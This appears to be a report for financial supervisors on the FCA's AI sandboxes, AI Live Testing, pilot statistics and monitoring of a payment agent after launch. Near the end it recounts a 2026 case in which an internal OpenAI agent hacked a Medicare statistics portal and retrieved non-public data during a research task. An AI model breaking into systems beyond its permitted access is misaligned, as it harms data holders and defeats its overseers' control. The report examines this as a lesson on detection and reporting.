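The FCA created the Regulatory Sandbox, the oldest of these schemes, in 2015. Other authorities copied it, and by 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). A company can ask the regulator to waive a particular rule, and the two agree on a limited number of users and on safeguards for them, according to PYMNTS's *Inside the UK's Regulatory Sandbox*. The company still has to obey the law. Of the 77 firms that applied in the second round, only 31 met the criteria and 24 were ready to test, according to Central Banking's *FCA regulatory sandbox success paves way for new firms to enter*.

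The Supercharged Sandbox, which opened in September 2025, is for firms still experimenting with AI. They get computing power, AI tools, mentors and synthetic data that imitates real financial records. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page reports that 22 of 132 applicants joined the first cohort and 21 of 199 joined the second, which runs until 31 December 2026. The second cohort's projects include safer agent-led payments. The technology companies NayaOne and NVIDIA support the programme, and the FCA added Anthropic in July, so participants can build with its Claude models.

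AI Live Testing is for firms that have a working AI system and plan to launch it within months.

| | Regulatory Sandbox | Supercharged Sandbox | AI Live Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Firms with a new product of any kind, ready to test | Firms developing an AI idea | Firms with a mature AI system, close to launch |
| Data and customers | Real customers, in small numbers and for a short time | Synthetic and curated data | Real customers in a controlled live market |
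| What the FCA gives | Guidance, and sometimes waivers or changes to rules | Computing power, tools, data and mentors | Regulatory and technical advice, and possibly guidance or waivers |
| What the FCA can learn | Where its rules obstruct a product, and how early customers fare | What firms are trying to build | How a system behaves in use, and which ways of evaluating it work |

Good results from the Supercharged Sandbox are the same kind of evidence as a firm's own simulated tests and have the same weaknesses. A supervisor should also check that the firm launched the same agent it tested there, because a small company that built its agent on Claude might switch to a cheaper model once its access ends.

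### How AI Live Testing began

The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (April 2025) responded to firms' caution. Most were using AI for internal work, and firms had asked for a safe place to test and deploy it. The FCA wanted to explore questions its rules leave open, such as how to tell whether a model is robust enough, how much bias a firm should remove, and what follows if nobody can explain a model's output.

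It proposed to explore "output-driven validation", a term it left undefined. Its questions suggest the term means judging a system by comparing its inputs with its outputs, without relying on an explanation of how the model works internally. Some respondents later argued that consistently good outcomes might provide enough assurance even where a firm can't explain each step. Others wanted firms to watch for changes in the model and also for "outcome drift", a change in who gets accepted, refused or flagged.

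Checking outputs suits an outcome duty, but someone has to know what the right output was. This is easy for a £900 rent payment but hard for the £150 transfer that leaves a customer without heating. Output checks also cover only the situations that have come up. An engineer who understands why an agent pays the right landlord can make some prediction about a landlord with two bank accounts, while one who has only seen correct payments has to wait for such a case or create a test for it.

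The FCA received 67 responses, which it summarised in September 2025. Only 15 came from regulated firms. The other 52 came from universities, charities, trade bodies, technology companies and others, including businesses that sell AI or advice about it. One of those businesses, Advai, became the FCA's technical partner. The general welcome for the programme is therefore weaker evidence of demand among banks than the total suggests. Respondents did describe a believable problem they called "proof of concept paralysis", in which a trial works but nobody dares to launch the product. They hoped "regulatory comfort", perhaps through individual guidance, would help.

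They disagreed about whether anyone can adequately evaluate the most capable models. Some pointed out that a model can behave very differently in use than in validation. A few raised unlikely events with severe effects, which are hard to test for at any scale.

### What participants do

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, issued in January 2026, divide participation into three phases:

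1. **Discovery:** the firm and the FCA discuss the system's purpose, governance, technical design and main risks.
2. **Framework validation:** they examine the firm's plans for testing and monitoring, mainly by asking how well these address the risks they have identified.
3. **System testing:** the firm runs the system with real customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures, then evaluates the results jointly with the FCA.

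Advai's staff provide technical support. They work on FCA laptops under confidentiality agreements, and the FCA shares with them everything that firms submit. The programme doesn't include auditing or certification. The FCA can suspend a firm's participation at any time, and would reconsider that participation if the firm materially changed what the AI does.

The FCA examines the whole system, including its controls and the people who oversee it. Ed Towers, head of the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, explained in *AI Live Testing* (2026) that the regulator can understand an AI system's risks only in the context of its specific use.

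The FCA named the first cohort in 2025 and announced the second during UK FinTech Week (FCA, 2026). The 15 places across the two cohorts have gone to 14 firms, because Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both.

| Cohort | Firms | Uses include |
|---|---|---|
| First, from October 2025 | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling, help with spending and saving decisions |
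| Second, from April 2026 | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS | Agentic payments, support for investment decisions, credit score insights, detecting money laundering, checking customers' identities |

Agentic payments and help with saving are the uses closest to the example agent. The announcements list firms and uses separately, so a supervisor at another firm can't use them to tell which firms are testing payments.

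### What the FCA has published so far

The FCA's October collection of good and poor practice is the main source of lessons. In November the FCA (2026) also launched an online resource with real examples of AI adoption to help firms identify trends and opportunities. Neither is an evaluation of AI Live Testing.

The FCA has delayed publishing that evaluation twice. It first proposed spring 2026, then moved the date towards the end of 2026 because testing and evaluating a system can take months. The page for *FS25/5* (2025), the FCA's summary of the responses, now gives the first quarter of 2027. The second cohort is due to finish testing by the end of 2026, so the later date should let the FCA include that cohort's results.

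The April 2025 proposal suggested that the FCA might measure success by how many firms applied and tested, which types of model they used and for what, the potential effect on markets, and "evidence of positive outcomes for consumers and markets". The last measure is closest to the Consumer Duty. A supervisor would learn more if the FCA also published how many customers and actions each test covered, what harm the firms found, and whether any firm changed or abandoned its product as a result. A report saying only that 14 firms had tested AI successfully would give her almost nothing to compare the example agent with.

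### Keeping testing apart from supervision

Respondents wanted the FCA to keep its dealings with firms in AI Live Testing separate from its supervision of those firms. The FCA's summary doesn't record their reasons, but other comments in it suggest some. Firms feared that the FCA might later decide they had not tested a supplier's model enough. Senior managers feared personal consequences because they weren't sure what counted as reasonable steps. A few firms asked for a safe harbour, under which those that shared their findings, including failures, would receive "proportionate regulatory comfort".

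If a firm expects its supervisor to hear about every mistake it reports, it will probably bring its safest product to the programme, choose easy tests and report as little as it can. The FCA would then learn little about the products that worry it most.

Separating testing from supervision can also leave supervisors without useful information. Imagine that during a trial in May the example agent pays nine bills to closed accounts. The firm fixes the fault and launches in September with a report that shows no outstanding problems. A supervisor who didn't know about the nine payments might never ask how the firm tested the fix, or whether the money came back in time for customers to pay their bills another way. She also can't compare firms, because she may have seen only one way for an agent to ask customers for approval, while the testing team may have seen several.

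Testing can't be fully separated from supervision. The FCA's Principle 11 requires a firm to tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to be told, and that would include serious harm to customers during a test. The January 2026 terms contain no promise to keep findings from supervisors. The FCA commits to handling confidential information in line with its legal obligations, but says that insights may inform its other work. Supervisors can also require a firm to hand over its own trial records.

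A reasonable compromise would be for the testing team to share methods and common faults with all supervisors, but to name a firm only if customers were harmed or it left a serious fault unfixed. Unnamed firms would be fairly easy to identify, since a cohort has only seven or eight firms and perhaps one or two of them are testing payments. But firms would still have a reason to report a fault early and fix it.

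### How much a pilot rules out

Suppose the example agent's firm runs a three-month pilot with 2,000 customers and the agent takes 20 actions a month for each, or 120,000 in total. If none of them causes harm, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 40,000 on the harm rate. At full scale, with 2 million actions a month, that means up to about 50 harmful actions a month, compared with up to 2,000 after 3,000 clean simulated tests.

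However, the 120,000 actions involve only 2,000 people, and an agent that misunderstands one customer's finances will probably do so repeatedly. It's safer to count customers. If the pilot harms none of the 2,000, the upper bound on the share harmed is 3 in 2,000, or 150 of the full 100,000 customers over a similar period. In the worst case, every action the agent takes for those 150 people is harmful, which makes 3,000 harmful actions a month instead of the 50 calculated by counting actions.

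Rare circumstances are a bigger problem. Suppose the agent fails only when a court has appointed someone else to manage the customer's money, which is true of 1 customer in 5,000. The chance that a pilot of 2,000 randomly chosen customers includes no such customer is (1 − 1/5,000)^2,000, or about 67%. So the pilot would probably show no failures, although about 20 customers would be at risk after the full launch. Extending the pilot to a year wouldn't help, because the customers would be the same. The firm would need about 15,000 customers for a 95% chance of including at least one who is affected.

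Inviting a few people in this position to take part, or simulating them, would be far cheaper. The firm can do this only for circumstances it has thought of, so it should go back to its list of foreseeable harms and check whether the pilot included anyone who could have suffered each one. If the pilot didn't, its clean result is no evidence about that harm.

A pilot can miss situations that arise only at certain times of year. If it runs from April to June, the agent never handles Christmas spending or winter heating bills, and about three-quarters of customers with annual car insurance won't renew it during the pilot. The model may also change partway through. If the supplier updates it after two months, only the last 40,000 actions test the version the firm will launch, and the upper bound on harmful actions rises from 50 a month to 150.

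A pilot shows things that simulation can't. Respondents to the FCA valued the chance to see how a system performs with a firm's other software, messy data and real users. A pilot is also small enough for the firm to speak to everyone in it. Calling 2,000 customers for 15 minutes each would take 500 hours, about three months' work for one person. Those calls might uncover harms that aren't recorded in the agent's log, such as a customer being left without heating for a weekend.

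### Why a pilot can look safer than the full product

Firms volunteer for AI Live Testing, and the FCA selects from those volunteers. The FCA requires a mature system, some prior testing, identified risks and a willingness to share findings. These conditions are sensible for a trial on real customers, but they exclude the firms most likely to cause harm, so the programme's results will probably make AI in finance look safer than it is.

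Customers also choose whether to take part. In the earlier example, 3,000 of the agent's 100,000 customers had irregular pay, so a random pilot of 2,000 would include about 60 of them. If they were half as likely as others to volunteer, there would be about 30. Even if none of those 30 came to harm, the agent could still be harming about one in ten customers with irregular pay, or 300 people. A firm that recruits from its own staff or its keenest app users will have an even less typical sample.

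Staff also watch the AI more closely during a trial. The FCA's proposal describes a hypothetical lender that limits how many loans its AI makes, or adds human oversight, during the test. These precautions protect customers, but the results then reflect the combined performance of the AI and the people supervising it. If four people check the example agent's unusual payments during the pilot, the firm would need 200 to give 100,000 customers the same attention, and it probably doesn't plan to hire that many.

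The supervisor should therefore ask what the checkers caught. If they stopped 12 wrong payments, the pilot caused no harm, but the agent attempted a harmful payment once in every 10,000 actions. Without the checkers, it would make about 200 such payments a month at full scale. The firm could also run the pilot's last month with only the safeguards it intends to keep, while setting low payment limits and promising to refund any loss.

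Fraudsters are likely to pay less attention to a pilot than to the finished product. Few will study an agent with 2,000 customers, most of whom they can't identify, but a forged email that works on an agent with 100,000 customers could be worth a great deal. Three months of a pilot without a successful attack is therefore weak evidence that the agent can resist one, and the firm still needs testers who try to commit fraud through the agent.

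### What research on sandboxes has measured

Economists have studied the UK's Regulatory Sandbox in some detail, mostly to learn whether it helps young companies grow. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, published the best-known study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, in 2020 and later revised it. It uses data on capital raised by UK financial technology firms between 2014 and 2019. Because firms entered the sandbox at different times, the study could compare those already in it with similar firms outside.

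The economists found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The firms were also more likely to survive and filed more patents. The sandbox increased capital more for smaller and younger firms, and less for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. The economists concluded that the sandbox reduces investors' uncertainty and the cost of dealing with regulation.

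Hellmann and colleagues, at Oxford, were less sure that the sandbox itself caused the improvement. They matched each sandbox firm with another young company of the same age and industry. In a sample of 46 pairs, the sandbox firms averaged about 22 employees and the others about 11. In a sample of 38 pairs, sandbox firms raised money in 17% of quarters, against 13% for the others. But the sandbox firms did not grow or raise money significantly faster after they entered than before. This suggests the FCA mainly picked stronger companies, though with so few firms the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. They did find that more start-ups appeared and raised money in an industry after one of its firms entered the sandbox.

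Neither study measured what happened to customers. The economists didn't compare complaints, losses, wrong payments or prices between sandbox products and others, or examine how well the products worked for vulnerable people. A firm that raised £5 million would have counted as a success even if it then overcharged its customers. The research gives a government that wants more start-ups some reason to run a sandbox, but supervisors can't conclude from it that products that have been through one will do less harm.

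### When outsiders read participation as approval

The funding results may partly reflect a belief that the FCA has checked the firms it admits. Finextra's *Sandboxes help fintech startups raise money* describes the BIS view that sandboxes help firms find finance by reassuring investors who worry about regulation. Hellmann and colleagues quote a 2018 report by Deloitte, which interviewed participating firms. The firms said acceptance had made them more credible with customers as well as investors, although the FCA had insisted that it doesn't pick winners.

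The FCA states on its Supercharged Sandbox page that participation "does not indicate FCA approval, endorsement, or authorisation of a product or service". The entry criteria are consistent with this, since they cover relevance, innovation, feasibility, potential benefits and the need for support, and none requires a firm to show that its product is safe. But a firm can give the impression of endorsement without saying anything false. SymphonyAI (2025), a US software company, announced that the FCA had selected it through a competitive process that assessed innovation potential, technical feasibility and "regulatory impact", for a programme in a "supervised regulatory environment". A bank looking for a supplier might easily conclude that the regulator had examined the product and liked it.

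AI Live Testing carries a greater risk of this, because the FCA discusses a firm's controls and evaluates its results. If the example agent's firm took part and later lost customers' money, it might tell the supervisor that her own colleagues had seen the design. She should ask what they saw. They may have reviewed a version with a £100 limit and 2,000 customers, in which case their comments are weak evidence about one with a £500 limit and 100,000 customers. The firm has a much better defence if the FCA gave it written individual guidance, and it followed that guidance in the circumstances it covered, than if it relies on friendly remarks in a meeting.

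Taking part in a sandbox or live testing is still modest evidence in a firm's favour, because the firm let outsiders question its plans and probably fixed some faults as a result. A supervisor can give the firm credit for those fixes if she sees records of the risks it agreed with the FCA, the measures it chose, the results and what it changed. A certificate of participation or a slide with the FCA's logo shows only that the firm took part.

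### Hong Kong's GenA.I. Sandbox

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, runs a similar programme but involves its supervisors more openly. It created the GenA.I. Sandbox with Cyberport, a government-owned technology centre, for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (HKMA, 2025) describes the first cohort, in which 10 banks and four technology partners tested 15 uses chosen from more than 40 proposals. For the second cohort, the HKMA selected 27 uses from over 60 proposals, involving 20 banks and 14 technology partners (HKMA, 2025).

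The programme resembles the Supercharged Sandbox more than AI Live Testing. Banks ran technical trials on Cyberport's supercomputer, using public data, their own records or synthetic data, and many hid or replaced customers' details. They typically kept back about 10% of their data for a final test. This is good practice, but the held-back data came from the same collection as the rest, so it could lack the same rare types of customer. The HKMA chose projects for their innovation, complexity, value to the industry and fair use of the shared computers. As in London, these criteria favour interesting products over those most likely to cause harm.

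The published results mostly concern efficiency. Banks cut the time needed to prepare reports of suspicious transactions by 30% to 80%, and reduced some document processing from a day to about five minutes, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*. These figures don't measure whether the reports were better or whether customers were treated fairly.

Hong Kong has gone further in connecting the sandbox to supervision. Banks in the programme receive "targeted supervisory feedback" while they develop their systems. When the first cohort finished in October 2025, the HKMA's executive director for banking supervision wrote to every authorised institution to share the lessons and encourage their use (HKMA, 2025). The lessons cover practical matters such as preparing data, evaluating outputs and reducing false answers. A supervisor can therefore ask any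 bank in Hong Kong, including those that never applied to the sandbox, what it did with them.

Proposals rose by about half between the cohorts, which suggests that this openness hasn't deterred banks. But a bank has less to fear from its supervisor when its experiment uses masked data on a shared computer. It might be much less willing to let the supervisor watch if the agent were paying real customers' rent.

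## Judging monitoring after launch

Tests and pilots can't cover everything that will happen to an agent after launch. A supervisor therefore needs to know whether the firm would notice if the agent began to harm people, and how quickly.

### What firms must monitor

The FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes* requires a firm to regularly monitor the outcomes that customers get from its products, communications and support. The firm must be able to tell whether its products meet the needs of the people who buy them and offer fair value, and whether customers get the information and support they need. It must also be able to identify whether any group of customers gets different outcomes than another group with the same product, and whether its own acts or omissions have harmed anyone, neither of which it can determine from an overall average.

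The rules don't set how often firms must monitor a product, because that depends on the firm, the product and its target market. A yearly check might suit a product that rarely changes, but may be too infrequent for the example agent, which takes about 67,000 actions a day. The FCA also lets firms decide which records to keep, within its general record-keeping rules, so no rule lists what an agent's log must contain.

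A firm that finds a problem must have a process for identifying the root cause and take appropriate action. This applies when one group gets worse outcomes than another, even if the average is good. A firm that has no direct contact with customers should make reasonable efforts to learn what happens to them. If the example agent's maker sold it through another company's budgeting app, the maker couldn't leave all monitoring to that company.

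A firm can track its own activity with process measures, such as the number of tasks completed, or track what happened to its customers with outcome measures, such as fees incurred or mandates exceeded. One kind of measure can improve while the other worsens, as would happen with most of the harms on the example agent's list.

| Harm | Process measure that looks good | Outcome measure that would reveal the harm |
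|---|---|---|
| Rent goes to a fraudster | The agent paid 99.9% of bills on time | Money sent to the wrong payee, and how much the firm recovered |
| A transfer leaves too little for the energy meter | Every transfer succeeded | Customers who ran short of money for essentials within three days of a transfer |
| The agent locks away savings that the customer soon needs | Average interest rose | Customers who borrowed, or paid a withdrawal fee, soon afterwards |
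| The agent splits a bill to get around a limit | No single payment broke the limit | Bills whose combined payments exceeded the mandate |
| The agent pays a bill in full instead of half | It answered every request within a minute | Overdraft fees and reversed payments |

Process measures are still useful. If the agent stops completing tasks, customers will soon miss bill payments, and a count of completed tasks would show the problem within minutes. But the firm can't use that count as evidence that customers are doing well.

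### What the FCA found at insurers

In December 2023 the FCA asked 20 larger insurance firms for their latest board or committee reports on customer outcomes. The group included general insurers, life insurers, intermediaries and outsourcing companies. In 2024 the FCA reported that many of the firms needed to improve. The best ones defined the outcomes they wanted, chose measures for them, investigated poor results and checked whether their response had worked.

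The most common confusion was between process and outcome. Firms often told their boards how many value assessments were overdue but said little about what the completed ones had found. A firm could have no overdue assessments and still sell poor-value insurance. Some reports contained plenty of data but no explanation of what it meant. Few firms could clearly show that monitoring had led them to improve outcomes.

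Firms also didn't consistently compare groups of customers. Those that compared them, for example by age or by how long they had been customers, found differences and looked into them. Other firms may well have had similar differences without knowing it.

The review covered only large firms, and the FCA saw their board papers but not all the data behind them. Most of the papers dated from the last quarter of 2023, a few months after the Duty came into force, so some of the weaknesses may have arisen because the Duty was new. The FCA gave each firm individual feedback and said it would consider using its supervisory tools where appropriate.

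The FCA then published several related reviews. One in December 2024 covered the annual board reports of 180 firms, according to Roberts in *FCA releases best practices for Consumer Duty board reports*. Later reviews covered complaints, vulnerable customers, and home and travel claims. The closest successor is the FCA's *Outcomes monitoring*, published in July 2026, which drew on board reports, information requests and a survey of 56 firms in various sectors.

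Three years into the Duty, the FCA still found firms that measured activity instead of outcomes. Many had set thresholds they couldn't clearly justify. Some combined all vulnerable customers into one figure, which could hide a problem affecting only people with health conditions, or only the recently bereaved. Others had agreed on a remedy without testing whether it worked. The two reviews covered different firms, so we can't tell from them whether the industry has improved, but the Duty is no longer new enough to explain these weaknesses.

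Even the FCA's good examples can include weak evidence of customer outcomes. One firm added an in-app chat that used AI to direct customers to the right team, and cut its average first response time from 22 hours to under 2 minutes. This is a process measure, since a fast reply may not solve the customer's problem. The firm also cut its average time to resolve a query from 4 days to under 3 hours, which is better evidence if customers agreed that their problems were resolved.

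### A monitoring system for the example agent

The firm needs a log it can use to reconstruct each action. An entry should record what the agent did, what it had read, the customer's mandate at the time, any approval she gave and whether anyone later reversed the action. It should also record the version of the model, its instructions and its tools.

Version numbers help the firm find causes quickly. Suppose the supplier moves a tenth of the agent's actions to a new model, and the harm rate for those actions rises from 1 to 5 in 10,000. Total harmful actions would rise from 200 a month to 280, which might look like a bad month. Splitting the data by version would show a fivefold increase in the harm rate for the new model's actions, and the firm could go back to the old model while it re-tests the new one.

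The firm then needs to break down its outcome measures by customer group. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 customers are vulnerable, including the 3,000 with irregular pay. If 200 harmful actions each affect a different customer, the firm could report that 0.2% of customers were harmed that month. If all 200 customers are in the vulnerable group, the figure for that group is 4%. One firm told the FCA that its numbers were too low to divide vulnerable customers by type. The example agent's firm has a weaker case for saying this about routine measures, because its 5,000 vulnerable customers generate 100,000 actions a month.

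Each measure needs a threshold at which somebody acts. The FCA praised a firm that set targets from its past performance, reviewed them at least once a year and challenged any that looked too easy. A new agent has no past performance, so the firm has to base its first thresholds on the most harm it will accept. If it accepts at most one payment to the wrong person per 100,000 actions, and the agent takes 2 million actions a month, it should expect no more than 20 such payments a month, or about two every three days.

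An alert at three wrong payments in a day would go off by chance about once a month even if the agent stayed within that limit, and staff might learn to ignore it. An alert at five would go off by chance about once in four years, but it could miss a smaller rise in errors. The firm might use four, which would give a false alarm roughly every seven months, and add a weekly total to catch slow increases. It could also investigate every payment to a suspected fraudster, because the fraudster may try the same trick on other customers. A supervisor doesn't have to agree with the threshold, but the firm should be able to explain it in this way.

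Complaints will reveal some harms the firm hasn't thought of, but they arrive late and only from customers who notice a problem and report it. As in a pilot, the firm could also phone perhaps 50 customers a month whose balances fell sharply after a transfer.

Finally, somebody must have the authority to pause the agent. The agent takes about 2,800 actions an hour, so if a new fault affects one action in 100, waiting 12 hours overnight for the head of product to decide would allow more than 300 further harmful actions. Staff on duty should be able to pause it without her permission, including at weekends. They should also be able to stop only part of it, such as payments to new payees, because a complete shutdown could leave customers' rent unpaid. The supervisor can ask when staff last practised pausing the agent and how long it took.

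### Why random samples miss rare harms

Many firms check quality by having staff review a random sample of cases, which works well for common errors but often misses rare ones. At a harm rate of 0.01%, the example agent's 2 million monthly actions include 200 harmful ones. If staff review 500 actions chosen at random, they have a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.9999^500) of finding at least one harmful action.

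In the other 95% of months, the firm finds nothing in its review and reports a perfect score to the board. By the 3/n rule, 500 clean results can only rule out harm rates above about 0.6%, which would be 12,000 harmful actions a month. Even after a year of these reviews, the firm would have only a 45% chance of having found any of the 2,400 harmful actions the agent would have taken.

Staff would have to review a larger sample, about 30,000 actions a month, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At three minutes each, this would take 1,500 hours, or the full-time work of about ten people.

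The firm is much more likely to find harmful actions if it knows which group of actions to review. Suppose all 200 harmful actions are among the 100,000 actions, 5% of the total, that the agent takes for vulnerable customers. The harm rate in that group is 0.2%. Reviewing 500 of those actions raises the chance of finding at least one harmful action to 1 − 0.998^500, or 63%, for the same 25 hours of work. Reviewing 1,500 would raise it to 95%.

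The risk is that the firm looks in the wrong place.

| Actions reviewed each month | Harm spread evenly | All harm among vulnerable customers | All harm among other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from all customers | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 500 from vulnerable customers | 4.9% | 63% | 0% |
| 250 from each of these pools | 4.9% | 41% | 2.5% |

Including random checks in a targeted sample loses some of the benefit of targeting but adds a small chance of finding an unexpected problem. Firms can also focus on new payees, recently changed bank details and unusually large transfers, and should adjust the mix as they learn where harm occurs.

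These percentages assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they review. To recognise the harm in the energy-meter case, they would need the customer's balance over the following days as well as the log. If reviewers recognise only half the harmful actions, the 4.9% falls to about 2.5%.

Finding one harmful action in a sample of 500 is consistent with a monthly total of anywhere from about 100 to 22,000. The firm should treat the finding as a reason to search the whole log for similar cases, rather than as an estimate of the rate.

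### What automated review adds

Software can check every action, usually on the same day, and much of this checking needs only simple rules. A program can compare each payment with the mandate, add up payments for the same bill, look for duplicates and check the customer's balance three days after each transfer. When the firm learns of a new harm, it can add a rule and run that rule on old records.

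Such rules depend on accurate data. One firm in the FCA's July review found that it had miscategorised some payments to the tax authority and had missed some gambling. It corrected its categories and recorded a 12.8% improvement in accuracy. If the example agent's firm labels payments for prepayment meters as shopping, a rule that protects money for heating will miss the customers who need it.

Other checks require judgement, such as whether an email looks forged or whether the customer meant half the bill. Firms can use another AI model for these. According to the consultants Manchanda and Lovegrove in *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, firms already widely use AI to scan large volumes of customer interactions for evidence about the quality of support. They add that this use of AI needs its own governance, and calculations about rare harms support this view.

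Suppose the reviewing model catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Each month it would flag 180 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Staff would need more than 500 hours to check them all. Tired staff who find that 98% of flags are false may start dismissing the real ones. If the firm cut the false flags to 0.05% of harmless actions without missing more harmful ones, the checking would take about 59 hours.

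The 20 harmful actions that the model missed are harder to find because they are among nearly 2 million unflagged ones. A random review of 500 unflagged actions has about a 0.5% chance of finding one. The firm can instead plant known harmful cases, as in the grader's pre-launch tests. If the model catches 180 of 200 planted cases, its true detection rate for harms of that kind is probably between 85% and 94%.

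Planted cases cover only harms the firm has thought of, so the firm should also use complaints as a check. If complaints lead staff to 20 confirmed cases of harm in a month, and the model had flagged only 12 of them, that suggests a detection rate closer to 60%, although 20 cases are too few for a precise figure. The firm should add the eight missed cases to the next set of planted records.

A supervisor shouldn't accept high agreement with human reviewers as proof that the model works. In the FCA's review, a firm tried an AI tool that assesses whether communications might confuse customers. The tool's results largely matched earlier human testing of a handful of them. This was a sensible first check for that purpose, but it wouldn't be enough for rare harms. If 0.01% of cases were harmful, a program that never flags anything would agree with perfect human reviewers 99.99% of the time.

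The reviewing model may also share the agent's weaknesses. If both run on the same underlying model, an email that misleads one may mislead the other. The firm can reduce this risk by using a different model for the review, giving it the original emails and bank records instead of the agent's account of its actions, and keeping the simple rules as a separate check. The firm also needs to repeat the planted-case test whenever the reviewing model changes.

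### When a firm must tell the FCA

Besides the general duty of disclosure in Principle 11, the Handbook has detailed rules under which a firm must report a significant breach immediately once it knows of one or has information that reasonably suggests one. Whether a breach is significant depends on factors such as customers' losses, how often it happened, what it implies about the firm's systems and whether the firm was slow to find or fix it.

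A firm would rarely need to report a single nursery bill that its agent paid in full by mistake. If forged emails trick the agent into sending 12 customers' rent to the same account in one afternoon, the firm should probably tell the FCA that day, even if its engineers don't yet know the cause. Cases between these two are harder to judge. If a flaw costs 3,000 customers £4 each, the total loss might seem trivial, but if all 3,000 have irregular pay, the flaw may show that the firm isn't monitoring a group it knew to be at risk.

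A firm in a distribution chain must also notify the FCA if it becomes aware that another firm in the chain is not, or may not be, complying with the Consumer Duty. Because "may" sets a low threshold, the example agent's firm can't wait for proof if it learns that a budgeting app is selling the agent to people outside its target market. Most AI model suppliers don't owe the Duty, so the rule wouldn't normally require a bank to report its model supplier. The bank would still have to report the effect on its own customers if the FCA would expect to know.

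An Australian case in 2026 shows that notice can come late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used documents tabled in parliament, reports that an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June when it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, retrieved both public and non-public data.

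OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

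The damage seems to have been limited. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He still told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

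OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 more to report it. The FCA's rules didn't apply to this incident, but a supervisor should look for both failures, slow detection and slow reporting. If the example agent's firm were equally slow with a fault that caused 200 harmful actions a month, the fault would cause about 360 before the firm noticed and another 190 before it told the FCA.

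A notification rule by itself addresses only the delay between discovering harm and reporting it. It could even reward a firm for not looking, since a firm can't report what it hasn't found. The monitoring rules remove that advantage, because a firm that takes two months to discover serious harm may have breached them even if it then reports the harm within an hour. The supervisor should therefore ask when an incident began, when the firm's systems first recorded signs of it, when a person understood it and when the firm told the FCA. The firm should also know whom to contact, so that an urgent report doesn't end up in a general inbox.

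### The FCA's plan to use AI agents

A supervisor who receives monitoring reports from hundreds of firms can't read them all closely. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) describes short-staffed financial regulators turning to AI agents for the same reasons as banks. In October, the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervisory work and intervenes faster, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. In a more cautious draft speech later that month, Nikhil Rathi suggested that agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while people would still make the difficult judgements (EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026)).

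The most detailed proposal, the sixth recommendation of the Mills Review, would move supervision from occasional document reviews towards a continuous flow of data. The FCA's AI agents would sort firms' submissions, compare evidence with the FCA's expectations, draft requests for information and track unresolved problems. They could recommend actions or prepare them for approval, but not act alone, so they would stop at level 4 of Mills's scale.

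The largest benefit would come from comparing firms. Suppose five banks offer agents like the example agent, all on the same model, and each sees two wrong payments on the same day. None reaches its own alert threshold of four. Together they have ten, when they would expect three or four at most, and a total that high would occur by chance only about once in 14 months. No single bank could see this pattern, but the FCA could see it and warn all five that day.

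To judge monitoring after launch, regulators would need timely, structured data from firms. For agent products, the minimum would probably be the number of actions, the number of harmful ones by type and customer group, the model version, and the dates on which the firm found and fixed each problem. Firms would also have to define harm the same way. If one bank counts transfers that leave customers without heating money and another counts only payments to the wrong person, the first will look worse because it monitors more carefully. An FCA agent that ranked firms on these figures would send supervisors to the first bank instead of the second.

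Mills leaves open how much of this data must be machine-readable, and recommends studying this more closely before the FCA's agents communicate widely with firms' agents. He expects large firms to be ready first, and small ones to need simpler systems and more time. He also warns that closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking unless the FCA adjusts how much harm it will tolerate before it acts. Otherwise, a regulator that sees every error as it happens might respond to all of them.

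The FCA could find the pattern across the five banks from daily totals, without a live copy of every customer's transactions, and supervisors could then ask for individual records. This would protect customers' privacy and reduce the cost to firms. But the totals are reliable only if the monitoring behind them is, and a bank that reviews 500 random actions a month will usually report finding no harm. The FCA would therefore also need to know how each firm looked for harm and what share of planted cases it caught.

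## Weighing the evidence and choosing a response

By this stage a supervisor may have a list of harms, design notes, a test report, pilot results and several months of monitoring data. These records won't always agree. The example agent may have passed 3,000 tests while its customers complained about late bills. Or it may have no recorded problems because nobody checked for them. The supervisor needs to work out what the records show together before deciding what to do about the firm.

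### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Engineers usually call it a safety case. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted it.

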